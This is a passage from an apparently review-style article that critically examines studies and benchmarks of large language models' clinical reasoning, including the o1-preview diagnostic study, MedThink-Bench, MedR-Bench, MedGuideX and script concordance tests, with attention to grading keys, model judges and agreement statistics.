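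Brodeur and colleagues correctly attribute the low kappa to the imbalance in the marks. When nearly every plan is good, graders have few chances to show they can recognise a bad one, so the physicians may have graded with great care. But they disagreed about 17 plans, and after they discussed their disagreements, 17 plans, not necessarily the same ones, were below the top mark. Because disagreements were as common as low marks, the study gives little reason to trust the distinction between an "exactly right" plan and a merely helpful one.

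In the emergency experiment, by contrast, two graders gave the same mark only 54% of the time, yet their kappa was 0.51. They used a scale from 0 to 5, on which chance agreement is much lower. Judged by kappa, the emergency grading appears more reliable than the test-plan grading, despite its much lower raw agreement.

### Management, landmark cases and probabilities

The study's largest gap between the model and doctors was on five vignettes about managing a patient's care, scored with a key that 25 physicians had helped develop. o1-preview's median score was 89%. In an earlier study of the same vignettes, GPT-4 had scored 42%, doctors with access to GPT-4 41%, and doctors with conventional resources, such as medical reference sites, 34%.

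*Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, by allenlimd, reprints a critical letter to *Science* which argues that this marking key rewards long lists. One question, about a patient losing weight, has 22 items worth a total of 19 points. An abdominal CT scan and screening for food insecurity each earn one point, and a response loses no points for adding tests the patient doesn't need. A doctor who lists only the three tests that matter cannot score well. The letter concedes that a question on antibiotics gives no points for wrong choices.

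It finds the same weakness in the test plans. For a patient with Crohn's disease, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, and still got a 1. (The model had suggested the biopsy only if other findings pointed to leukaemia, a condition that the letter leaves out.)

The objection about length is a good one and applies to any marking key that only adds points, but it probably does not explain the whole gap. GPT-4 is not terse, yet it scored 42% on the same vignettes, only 8 points above the doctors with conventional resources. Unless GPT-4's answers were far shorter than o1-preview's, something besides length must account for the difference between the two models' scores. Brodeur and colleagues could have checked this by limiting answer length or deducting points for unnecessary tests.

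The letter also points out that in five of the six experiments, the doctors' scores came from earlier publications that used different graders. The cases were the same, but somewhat stricter grading in the earlier study would widen the gap.

On six landmark diagnostic cases, o1-preview's advantage was less certain. Brodeur and colleagues took the cases from an earlier randomised trial of GPT-4. The cases are based on a 1994 study of diagnostic software, and researchers have never made them public, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Answers earned points for naming possible diagnoses, findings that support or oppose each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps. o1-preview's median score was 97%, compared with 92% for GPT-4 and 74% for doctors using conventional resources.

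None of these differences was statistically significant. The model's estimated lead over the doctors was 20.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 40.9). With only six cases, this result is compatible with both no advantage and a very large one. The letter presents it as a sign that the model's lead shrinks when a test requires focused judgement, but the interval is too wide to support that.

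The remaining experiment tested whether the model could estimate how likely a disease is before and after a test result. The researchers ran each question 100 times and compared the answers with reference ranges from the medical literature and with estimates from 553 practitioners. o1-preview's estimates were slightly better than GPT-4's overall and varied much less than the practitioners' estimates. In a case about a possible blockage of blood flow to the heart, the reference probability after a positive test was 2% to 11%. In the 2024 preprint, o1-preview's median estimate for this case is 10.9%, while those of GPT-4 and the practitioners are both near 70%.

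The preprint also reports some large errors. In a case about a urinary tract infection, the probability after a positive test should have been at most 8.3%, but o1-preview's median estimate was 90%, and the practitioners estimated 80%. R-IDEA would not detect a mistake like this, because a note gets points for citing a positive test even if the test means little.

### The emergency patients

The last experiment used the records of 76 real patients, chosen at random from those admitted to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center through the emergency department. o1, GPT-4o and two attending internists each received the information available at three points: on arrival, after the emergency doctor's assessment, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point, they listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other internists, who had worked out the final diagnosis from the full record,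 graded the lists.

| Exact or very close diagnosis in the list | Arrival | After emergency doctor | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67.1% | 72.4% | 81.6% |
| First internist | 55.3% | 61.8% | 78.9% |
| Second internist | 50.0% | 52.6% | 69.7% |

The differences were significant at the first two points but not at admission. This is the study's strongest experiment because the doctors and the model worked from the same records, the limit of five diagnoses removed the advantage of a long list, and the graders did not know whether a doctor or a model had written each list. When asked to guess, one grader answered "can't tell" 83.6% of the time and the other 94.4%.

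To keep the graders from recognizing the model by its prose, the researchers had to reduce each response to the names of the diseases, so the graders never saw a rationale. This is outcome grading, as in the tests of MAI-DxO, and the result cannot show that o1 reasoned well about these patients.

The study also leaves open how much the model relied on other people's reasoning. According to the preprint, the information recorded on arrival included a "presumptive diagnosis", much like the "?aneurysm" in the invented note. Later records included the doctors' reasoning and, by the time of admission, their assessment and plan. The two internists had the same hints, so comparing the model with them is fair, but nobody reran the cases with the hints removed.

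Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the experiment confirms that the models' diagnostic performance is not just a product of tidy vignettes, but does not mean that deploying them would improve care. Rodman thinks their most obvious use is to catch a doctor who may be heading in the wrong direction. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) gives an example. A patient with a blood clot in the lungs gets worse, the team suspects that the medication isn't working, and the model suggests that a history of lupus, which can inflame the heart, is the real explanation.

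Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency experiment a proof of concept. They note that the study covers only internal and emergency medicine and uses only text, although doctors also look at and listen to their patients. They want trials in real care settings, as do Hopkins and Cornelisse, who wrote the commentary *Science* published alongside the study. In Flinders University's *Medical AI moving faster than safety checks* (2026), the two argue that the measure of success must be whether patients do better.

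In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield pointed out that the study does not analyse where the model goes wrong, or for whom. The model's errors might mostly affect elderly patients or people who do not speak English, and an average of 67% would not show that.

Kristen Panthagani, a doctor training in emergency medicine, raised a more basic objection in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*. The two comparison doctors were internists, who do not normally assess patients on arrival, and the model had no clear lead at admission, the stage at which internists usually take over. More importantly, an emergency doctor's first list is meant to put dangerous conditions first, not to predict the final diagnosis. For a patient with chest pain, the doctor will list a heart attack ahead of heartburn,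 even though heartburn is more common. With only five places, such a list may leave out the correct diagnosis and lose marks even though it does what the patient needs.

Panthagani would have measured how often the model missed a deadly condition. Brodeur and colleagues measured something similar for 18 simulated patients but report no such count for the 76 real ones.

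## Marking each step against an expert's reasoning: MedThink-Bench and MedR-Bench

R-IDEA can give a note the same score whether the diagnosis it supports is right or wrong. Marking keys written for each case avoid this problem, and several benchmarks now include them.

The benchmarks all follow a similar procedure. Experts write the reference steps for a case, or the researchers extract them from a published report. The model under test answers the case and explains its answer. A model judge then checks separately whether each reference step appears in that explanation. In some benchmarks, it also checks whether the tested model's own steps are correct. The researchers turn these verdicts into percentages for each case and average them across cases.

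### Two rationales with the same score

Here is an invented key for the man with the suspected aneurysm, with the verdicts on two rationales.

| Step in the key | Rationale A | Rationale B |
|---|---|---|
| His age and smoking make an aneurysm more likely | Yes | No |
| Sudden, severe pain fits a leak | Yes | Yes |
| Fainting suggests that he has lost blood | Yes | Yes |
| Low blood pressure suggests the same | Yes | Yes |
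| His earlier kidney stone makes another one plausible | Yes | No |
| A stone would not explain the low blood pressure | Yes | Yes |
| He must go straight to a hospital that can operate | No | Yes |
| Someone should ask whether he takes a blood thinner | No | Yes |

Suppose rationale A has ten steps. Six match steps in the key. Three more are correct but not in the key, such as that aneurysms are more common in men. The last, that a doctor can always feel a leaking aneurysm by pressing on the abdomen, is false. Nine of the ten steps are correct, so factuality is 90%. The rationale contains six of the key's eight steps, so completeness is 75%.

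Rationale B also has a completeness of 75%, but it leaves out only the smoking and the old kidney stone, which the doctor already knows about. Rationale A leaves out both steps about what to do next. A doctor who relied on Rationale A could lose an hour even if they agreed with every point about the diagnosis.

Factuality has the same weakness. A's one false step could seriously harm the patient, because a doctor who presses on the man's abdomen and feels nothing may rule out the aneurysm. A harmless error about how common aneurysms are would have lowered the score by the same ten points.

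### MedThink-Bench

*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, December 2025) introduced MedThink-Bench, which has 500 questions in ten fields, including diagnosis, treatment, pharmacology and ethics. Medical experts picked the questions from ten public datasets, including MedQA and MedMCQA, choosing ones that need several steps of reasoning. Two physicians wrote out the steps for each question, and a third settled any disagreement.

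Twelve models answered the questions, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several medical models, such as Google's MedGemma-27B. Newer models have since replaced most of them. The judge, a small and cheap model called GPT-4o-mini, received the question, the whole rationale and one reference step at a time, and answered yes or no for each step. A model could therefore present the steps in any order, or merge two into one, without losing marks. The score measures completeness, and MedThink-Bench has no separate score for factuality.

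To test the judge, ten medical professionals also graded the rationales. The experts' average scores ranged from 0.453 for the weakest model to 0.759 for the strongest, and the judge's from 0.482 to 0.769. The correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' was between 0.68 and 0.87, depending on the model. A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 when they have no such relation. The judge and the experts also ranked the models similarly. The published rank statistic, a Kendall's tau of 0.88, implies that they put 62 of the 66 possible pairs of the twelve models in the same order.

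The experts needed about 62 hours for this work on average. GPT-4o-mini needed 52 minutes, or 1.4% of the time, and cost 80 cents.

These results depend mostly on the key. Zhou and colleagues also ran the judge without one, so it had to estimate how many steps a question needed and how many the rationale contained. It scored every model between 0.823 and 0.907. Its correlation with the experts was never above 0.27, and it put only about 35 of the 66 pairs in the experts' order, barely better than chance. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) reports a similar failure on 40 clinical cases. Strong models that seemed able to check mathematical reasoning did badly when they marked clinical reasoning directly, because plausible steps are harder to tell from correct ones in medicine.

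The article describes the experts' grading in two ways. In one passage, the experts decided for themselves how many steps each question required. In another, they checked whether the rationale contained the steps in the key. If they used the key, the correlation shows that GPT-4o-mini can check a rationale against it about as well as a doctor can, but doesn't show that the key is good. If they worked without it, the result is more impressive, because the key would then agree with judgements that doctors reached independently.

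### More of the steps, fewer of the answers

MedGemma-27B had the highest reasoning score in MedThink-Bench but got only 38.4% of the answers right. The most accurate model, o3, got 69.2% right but did not lead on reasoning in any of the ten fields. HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, another medical model, also scored higher than o3 on reasoning, with an accuracy of 49%.

MedGemma's two scores imply that its rationales for wrong answers contained, on average, at least about 61% of the experts' steps. This minimum assumes that every rationale for a correct answer contained all the steps. If some were incomplete, the rationales for wrong answers must have contained more to reach the overall average of 0.759. A doctor could recognise most of a colleague's reasoning in such a rationale and be led to the wrong conclusion.

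Zhou and colleagues suggest that reasoning scores and accuracy differ because a model can reach a wrong answer through partly valid reasoning, or a right answer through flawed reasoning. They found examples of both. They conclude that a score for the rationale reflects a model's medical ability better than accuracy does, and that MedGemma outperforms o3 in medical reasoning.

The experiment supports a narrower claim, that MedGemma wrote down more of the steps the experts had listed. The key only adds points, so long rationales have an advantage. OpenAI also hides o3's full chain of thought, so the graders could mark only the explanation in its visible response. Perhaps o3 worked through the missing steps but left them out of that explanation.

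Memorisation is a less likely explanation. The team estimated that about a quarter of the questions had appeared in MedGemma's training data, the highest share for any model they could check. (They could not check o3.) On 200 questions that showed no sign of having appeared there, MedGemma's accuracy dropped but its reasoning score hardly changed. The physicians had also written the reference steps specially for the benchmark, so there was no published key to memorise.

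### MedR-Bench

*Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes its keys from published case reports instead. Its benchmark, MedR-Bench, has 1,453 cases, 957 about diagnosis and 496 about treatment. Of the total, 656 involve rare diseases. The scores below come from the March 2025 preprint, and *Nature Communications* published the study later that year. *Medmarks* (2026), an open-source collection of medical tests for language models, includes MedR-Bench.

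MedR-Bench uses only case reports published after July 2024, to reduce the chance that models had seen them in training. GPT-4o rewrote each report as a summary of the patient, a list of reasoning steps taken from the discussion section, and the final diagnosis or treatment. GPT-4o also judged the models' reasoning.

The judge first sorts the steps of a rationale into those that only restate the patient's details, those that repeat an earlier conclusion, those that are irrelevant and those that add to the reasoning. Only the last group counts as effective, and the efficiency score is the share of the rationale's steps that are effective. To score factuality, the judge searches the web for each effective step, summarises the top three pages and decides whether the step agrees with them. To score completeness, it looks for each reference step in the rationale.

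If one of the nine correct steps in rationale A merely repeated the man's blood pressure from the note, the rationale's efficiency would be 90% and its factuality would fall slightly, to eight out of nine.

Qiu and colleagues tested five reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025, all now superseded: o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Baichuan-M1. Given all the test results, the models diagnosed more than 80% of cases correctly, and DeepSeek-R1 did best, at 89.76%. Factuality was mostly above 90% and completeness mostly between 70% and 80%, so what the models wrote was usually true but left out about a quarter of the steps in the published reasoning. Gemini had the best scores for diagnostic reasoning, with 98.23% for factuality and 83.28% for completeness.

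QwQ shows how length affects these scores. On the same diagnostic cases, its efficiency was only 71.20% and its factuality 84.02%, but its completeness was 79.97%, the highest of the models with public weights. In treatment planning, it had the lowest efficiency and the highest completeness of all five models. A model that writes at greater length will include more of the expected steps, but also more mistakes and repetition for the doctor to read.

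In the treatment cases, most models scored above 95% for the factuality of their reasoning, but even the best model's plan matched the published treatment in only about 31% of cases. Many of the other plans may have been reasonable, since doctors can often treat the same disease in several ways. The judge was supposed to allow for this by consulting web pages as well as the report, but the preprint does not give a separate check of those verdicts. For rare diseases, the share of matching plans fell by about three or four points for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, while their reasoning scores hardly changed.

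The factuality check can also miss errors about the patient. As Qiu and colleagues describe it, the judge compares steps with web pages, not with the patient's record. It could therefore accept "His blood pressure is normal, so a serious bleed is less likely", which is sound as general medicine but wrong about this man. A step that only misquotes the record might not be checked at all, because restating the patient's details does not count as an effective step.

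### MedCaseReasoning and a model trained on guidelines

MedCaseReasoning, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, also uses published case reports and the reasoning clinicians wrote in them. In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) used the benchmark's 897 test cases to evaluate a small medical model, also called MedGuideX. They had turned recommendations from clinical guidelines into short computer programs. They ran these programs on invented patients to generate questions with known answers, then changed one detail at a time to see whether the answer changed. They trained the model on both the original and the altered questions.

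MedGuideX covered 62.8% of the clinicians' steps in MedCaseReasoning, compared with 50.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.0. But GPT-5.0 diagnosed 54.96% of the same cases correctly, while MedGuideX diagnosed only 41.36%. As with MedGemma and o3, the model that included more of the experts' steps got fewer answers right.

Shen and colleagues then asked two practising physicians to compare the two models' rationales on 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. The physicians did not know which model had written which response, and the order was random. Each judged 20 cases, including ten that both judged, for a total of 40 comparisons.

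| Which response is better? | MedGuideX | GPT-5.0 | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
| More complete | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| More valid reasoning | 23 | 6 | 11 |
| Closer to the evidence in the case | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| More concise | 17 | 16 | 7 |

(Shen and colleagues call the third quality "evidence faithfulness", which is not faithfulness in the sense used earlier.)

When choosing cases for this comparison, Shen and colleagues favoured those in which MedGuideX had the better rationale on these same four qualities. They also required MedGuideX to have covered at least as many of the reference steps as GPT-5.0 and to have written at least 500 characters. Blinding the physicians cannot correct for this selection. The vote of 36 to 3 shows that the physicians mostly agreed with the selection, but it does not measure how often doctors would prefer MedGuideX on ordinary cases. The team discloses all this and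 limits its conclusion to the selected cases.

Another of their experiments is more informative about reasoning and recommendations. They gave models a guideline and a patient, and asked what to do. MedGuideX chose the correct action in 68.3% of 300 cases. Two model judges then checked whether each response identified the decisive facts, applied the right rule and reached the correct action from them. Only 58.9% of the responses passed with one judge and 60.1% with the other. So in roughly one case in twelve, the recommendation was right but the written path to it was not good enough. (GPT-6.1 Sol had written the cases and the "correct" actions as well as serving as one of the judges, so the absolute numbers depend heavily on that one model.)

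The team also tried rewarding good reasoning during training, by having a model judge give extra credit to responses whose reasoning was consistent with a guideline. Average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 58.85% to 56.15%. This result comes from one training recipe with one judge, but it suggests that better marks for reasoning may not bring better answers.

### What a key can miss

A good rationale may use different steps from those in the key. An experienced emergency doctor might write only that an older smoker with sudden pain in his side and low blood pressure has a leaking aneurysm until proven otherwise, and must go to a surgeon now. That is excellent advice, but it contains perhaps four of the eight steps in the invented key. MedThink-Bench allows for differences in order and length, but it can't give credit for a sound argument that the experts did not write down. The rubric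 Jiang and colleagues proposed does accept other arguments, but it requires graders to judge whether they are sound.

Keys from case reports may also be incomplete, because the people who write the reports already know the diagnosis. They tend to explain why the evidence led to that diagnosis and may leave out suspicions that proved wrong, even though a doctor seeing the patient for the first time would have been right to pursue them. Qiu and colleagues accept that reports can omit steps, and treat the ones that remain as essential. They could not calculate completeness for the choice of tests, since reports rarely explain why the doctors ordered a particular test. That is a serious gap for a decision aid, which has to help doctors choose tests before anyone knows the diagnosis.

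Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that converting the reports with GPT-4o may also have introduced errors. If GPT-4o misread a discussion section, the mistake became part of the answer key, and a model that reasoned correctly would have lost marks for disagreeing with it.

Rationales A and B also differ greatly in the weight of their steps. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ismail, Chen and Merali that gave models five scenarios with 184 weighted marking criteria. The models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria, but only 32% to 42% of those that the clinicians had marked as essential to safety. More than half of the essential criteria were not met by any model. Five scenarios are very few, and they were designed to be hard. But if the pattern is general, the quarter of an expert's steps that a model misses probably includes a disproportionate share of the essential ones,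 so a completeness of 75% is worse than it sounds.

Jiang and colleagues recommend capping the score of any response that omits a safety-critical step, so that it can't make up the loss with minor points. Under that rule, rationale A would fail and B would pass. Neither MedThink-Bench nor MedR-Bench has such a cap in its main scores, which give every reference step in a case the same weight. (The NOHARM benchmark, described later, grades the recommendations themselves for harm.)

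### How far to trust the judge

The correlation of up to 0.87 in MedThink-Bench measures how closely the judge's marks rise and fall with the doctors', not whether the marks are the same. If doctors give four rationales 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a judge gives them 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the judge marks every rationale 0.2 higher. A hospital that required a score of at least 0.8 would accept two of these rationales using the judge's marks but only one using the doctors'.

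Some judge models give higher scores than others. Zhou and colleagues had ten models mark the same rationales by Llama 3.3 70B. The larger judges gave average scores between 0.522 and 0.553, while three small Llama models gave between 0.704 and 0.891. Changing the wording of the judge's instructions had much less effect, with scores ranging from 0.538 to 0.567. A MedThink-Bench score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model gave it.

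Other studies also rely on correlation. *Beyond the Individual* (2026), which tested a system for taking a patient's history, compared a model judge with licensed physicians on 150 outputs from each of two datasets. On one dataset, the correlations ranged from 0.664 to 0.862, and the study concludes that the judge is a usable substitute for physicians in large comparisons. The judge may be good enough for ranking systems, but with a correlation of 0.664, its score for any single patient could still differ a lot from the physicians' score.

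Zhou and colleagues also counted the judge's mistakes. On average, the experts would not have given about 15% of the judge's positive verdicts, and the judge missed about 16% of the experts' positive verdicts. These errors largely cancel out in an average, which helps explain why the judge's overall scores came so close to the experts', but they still matter to a doctor reading one rationale. In one example, Qwen3-32B considered a line of reasoning and later rejected it, and the judge gave it credit as if it had kept it. Reasoning models often try out ideas and drop them, so this kind of error could be common when a judge marks a full chain of thought.

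Qiu and colleagues checked their judge by having four people review 100 verdicts of each type. The reviewers judged 98% of the effectiveness verdicts correct, 99% of the factuality verdicts and 90% of the completeness verdicts. Here too, raw agreement means little if nearly every verdict is the same. If about 95% of the steps were factual, the sample contained only about five false ones, too few to show how reliably the judge detects them.

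In the MedGuideX study, a medical expert reviewed 50 of GPT-6.1 Sol's verdicts on written paths and agreed with 47, or 94%. This is more informative than the 99% figure because about 60% of the paths had passed. If the sample had a similar pass rate, chance alone would have produced about 52% agreement, and kappa would be close to 0.9. In both studies, though, the reviewers were assessing verdicts the judge had already given, and people are probably more inclined to accept a verdict than to reach it on their own.

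*Reliability without validity* by Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), the audit of 21 model judges mentioned earlier, gives more general grounds for caution. Besides the gap between raw agreement and kappa, it found that the ranking of the judges changed substantially from one benchmark to another, according to Jiang and colleagues. A judge that does well on exam questions may therefore do worse on case reports. The audit also found that some judges gave the same verdict when asked again, even though that verdict depended on the order in which they saw the responses. Repeating a test would not reveal this severe position bias.

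The audit did not concern medicine, and some of its findings may apply less to step marking. Position bias should matter most when a judge compares two responses, but in step marking the judge answers yes or no about a single step. Yes-or-no questions also seem to make judges more consistent. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues in which replacing broad ratings with such questions raised the average agreement between twelve model judges by 0.45, although this agreement was also not corrected for chance. Jiang and colleagues call the MedThink-Bench correlation promising but not settled, and want every study that uses a model judge to report chance-corrected agreement.

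A judge may also favour responses that resemble its own. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests reasoning over patients' records, GPT-5.5 is both the judge and one of the systems under test. The judge could still be biased towards one system, although the benchmark uses the same judge and instructions throughout so that differences in scores reflect the systems. The study examines this problem by regrading the same outputs and comparing a panel of judges using a chance-corrected statistic. Other overlaps are less obvious. GPT-5.4 wrote the example rationales on which MedGuideX trained, and GPT-5.4 mini then counted how many reference steps MedGuideX covered. GPT-5.0 comes from the same company, so it is hard to guess whether this helped MedGuideX, GPT-5.0 or neither.

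### How well clinicians agree

All these tests treat the experts' marks as the truth, but experts disagree with each other. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had five clinicians rate models' explanations of their predictions about whether a patient would die in hospital and whether a discharged patient would be readmitted within 30 days. It used the best-performing model for each task from a group that included GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o3-mini. The clinicians gave marks from 1 to 5 for accuracy and safety, for reasoning and completeness, and for clarity and usefulness.

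The clinicians' agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two graders, ranged from poor (0.26) on whether the reasoning was sound and complete to good (0.79) on whether the explanations were accurate and safe. Both figures came from the same task, predicting deaths from structured hospital data. The marks for reasoning were bunched together, with an average of 4.14, which tends to lower kappa. The usual form of this statistic also counts a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement.

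These values are not an upper limit for step marking, because the clinicians were giving overall ratings. Doctors would probably agree more often on whether a rationale mentions a blood thinner than on whether it deserves a 4 for completeness. But deciding which steps belong in the key requires the same kind of judgement on which the five clinicians differed. In MedThink-Bench, two physicians, and sometimes a third, chose the steps. Other physicians might have written a different key, which would have changed some models' scores.

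Zhu and colleagues also looked for errors in the explanations of 100 predictions. Of the explanations for 60 wrong predictions of a bad outcome, 28.3% contradicted the record or invented something, such as a disease the patient did not have. MedR-Bench's web search could easily miss such mistakes. The clinicians found none of these errors in the explanations for 39 correct predictions, and few other errors. In this sample, unlike in the arthritis study, bad explanations mostly accompanied wrong answers.

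This is some evidence that checking a rationale against the patient's record can help a doctor spot a bad prediction. The result may partly reflect hindsight, if the clinicians knew which predictions had failed and searched those explanations harder. False reassurance is usually the more dangerous mistake for a patient, and the sample contained only one case of it. The clinicians attributed that case to flawed logic, which Zhu and colleagues describe as the defining error of such cases.

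## Reasoning while the case is still open: the 21-model study and script concordance tests

Marking keys taken from case reports cover little of the reasoning doctors do before they know the diagnosis. Several recent studies try to grade this earlier reasoning, most by giving a model the case in stages.

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work with teaching cases on its website. The models ranged from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. The team did the work during 2025, and newer models have since replaced even the best of these.

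Each vignette begins with the patient's symptoms and history, and later adds the results of the examination and tests. Along the way, the model answers questions about which diseases could explain the symptoms, which tests to order, what the final diagnosis is and how to manage it. A fifth group of questions covers other points of reasoning. The model is told to select every option that applies. Medical students marked the responses against the manual's answer key, one student per response.

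The study's strictest measure is the failure rate, the share of questions that a model did not answer fully correctly. A fully correct answer had to include every correct option and no incorrect ones. The highest and lowest failure rates come from the study's abstract, as HealthDay (2026) reports it.

| Stage | Accuracy compared with choosing tests | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | 8 points lower | Above 80% in every model |
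| Choosing tests | (baseline) | In between |
| Management | 5 points higher | In between |
| Other reasoning questions | 8 points higher | In between |
| Final diagnosis | 13 points higher | Below 40% |

Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, announced it under the title *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*. The group said that every model failed to produce an "appropriate" differential more than 80% of the time. This overstates the result, because a differential can be appropriate without matching the answer key exactly. According to the medical newsletter Peter Attia MD, the models' accuracy on the differential was around 75% when partly correct answers earned credit.

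The two figures are compatible. Suppose a question lists six diseases, and a model has a 75% chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the others. It will get all six right only 18% of the time, so its failure rate will be 82%. The strict rule probably lowers scores less at the final diagnosis, where there is usually just one disease to name. Even with partial credit, though, the models were 21 points less accurate on the differential than on the final diagnosis, so this weakness seems real, although strict marking exaggerates it.

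No doctors took the test, so it is unknown how they would have scored. Rao and colleagues say they did not design the study to compare models with clinicians.

### The area of a five-sided plot

Rao and colleagues also introduced a summary score, PrIME-LLM, intended to reward models that do well at every stage. They mark a model's accuracy on a plot with five spokes, one for each group of questions, and join the marks to form a five-sided shape. The score is the area of that shape divided by the area for a model with perfect accuracy.

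The shape consists of five triangles, each with an area proportional to the product of the two accuracies that form its sides. The score is therefore (*ab* + *bc* + *cd* + *de* + *ea*) / 5, where *a* to *e* are the accuracies in order around the plot.

A model with an accuracy of 0.9 on every spoke scores 0.81. If one of the five accuracies falls to 0.3, two of the products fall from 0.81 to 0.27 and the score falls to about 0.59, while the ordinary average falls only to 0.78.

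Most of the drop from 0.78 to 0.59 comes from multiplying accuracies together, which lowers every imperfect score. A model with 0.78 on every spoke would score 0.78 × 0.78, or 0.61, so unevenness accounts for less than 0.02 of the drop.

PrIME-LLM seems to be mostly accuracy on a stretched scale. The two measures ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Rao and colleagues argue that PrIME-LLM reveals differences that accuracy hides, because the models' PrIME-LLM scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78 while their overall accuracy ranged only from 0.81 to 0.90. But squaring the lowest and highest accuracies gives 0.66 and 0.81, a spread at least as wide as that of the PrIME-LLM scores.

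The score also depends on the order of the spokes. A model with three accuracies of 0.9 and two of 0.3 scores 0.45 if the two low ones are next to each other and 0.38 if they are apart. A hospital would learn more from the five separate numbers.

Reasoning models averaged 0.76 on PrIME-LLM, and the other models averaged 0.67. The reasoning models' estimated advantage in plain accuracy was about 4 percentage points. This comparison is weak evidence about whether reasoning before an answer helps, because Rao and colleagues left reasoning turned off wherever it was optional. The reasoning models were also generally newer, and GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, was among the top performers.

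### Do the models settle too early?

Premature closure, a familiar cause of error among doctors, means settling on one diagnosis while others are still plausible. Rao and colleagues use it to explain the weak differentials. They argue that clinicians stay uncertain and refine the list, whereas models "collapse prematurely" onto a single answer. Jiang and colleagues accept this explanation and call the study the clearest empirical argument available for grading each stage of a case as well as the end.

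However, the failure rate is poor evidence of premature closure. A model can fail a differential question by leaving out a plausible disease or by including an implausible one, and only the omission resembles premature closure. A model that selected every option would also fail, despite making the opposite error. Rao and colleagues do not count the two kinds of error separately.

Better evidence comes from explanations that models write freely. In the original tests for *MedCaseReasoning* (2025), the best model, DeepSeek R1, covered 64.2% of the steps in the case reports. The steps models missed were commonly candidate diagnoses, or symptoms that ruled out a common disease. One would expect both omissions from a model that considers too few possibilities.

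*Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Yano, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in nine difficult kidney cases. In July 2025, four kidney specialists graded o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick on nine steps of each case. The models did worst at listing possible diagnoses and planning treatment, and best at summarising the patient and updating the diagnosis once results arrived. Premature closure cannot be the whole explanation, because the prompt required three diagnoses. Agreement between the specialists was also poor (intraclass correlation 0.36), so the differences between steps may be partly noise.

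None of these studies checks what a model does when new evidence contradicts its favourite diagnosis. Medical educators have a test that comes closer.

### The script concordance test

In a script concordance test, a "script" is the organised knowledge of a disease that a doctor recalls when seeing a patient who might have it. The test measures how people use that knowledge to interpret new information when the case is uncertain. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, explain how to build one. Each question gives a hypothesis and a new finding, and the test-taker rates how the finding changes the likelihood of the hypothesis, on a scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), with 0 for no effect.

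Here is an invented question about the man with pain in his side: "You are thinking of a kidney stone. You then find blood in his urine. The kidney stone becomes...?" Blood in the urine is common with stones but can also occur with a leaking aneurysm, so experts could reasonably disagree. Suppose a panel of 15 doctors answers as follows.

| Answer | Doctors who chose it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 |
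| −1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.33 |
| +1 | 9 | 1 |
| +2 | 2 | 0.22 |

The credit for an answer is the number of doctors who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. Someone who answers 0 gets 3/9, or 0.33. Someone who answers +2 has the direction right but gets only 2/9, or 0.22, because few doctors thought the finding was that strong.

McCoy, Swamy and colleagues (2025) assembled 750 of these questions from ten datasets, nine of them previously unreleased, for *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* They compared four models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. The version that *NEJM AI* published later in 2025 covered ten models. PcMED Project's summary, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, lists some of the scores. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%. GPT-4o scored 63.9%, ahead of three reasoning models: o1-preview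 (58.2%), DeepSeek R1 (55.5%) and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro (52.1%). The stronger models matched or beat students on several of the tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attendings.

o1-preview is the model that got full marks for 78 of 80 written assessments on R-IDEA. Being able to set out a well-organised argument evidently does not guarantee a good sense of how much one finding should count.

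The models chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely, and reasoning models were especially prone to these extreme answers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training models to write a chain of thought may encourage them to commit too early. That is possible, but the top scorer was also a reasoning model, so such training cannot always do more harm than good.

Overreacting to evidence is also a different fault from premature closure. A model that treats blood in the urine as near-proof of a stone may stop considering an aneurysm. But a model that overreacts to every finding could just as easily abandon a correct diagnosis when the next result arrives. Graders can tell which happens only by following the same patient through several findings.

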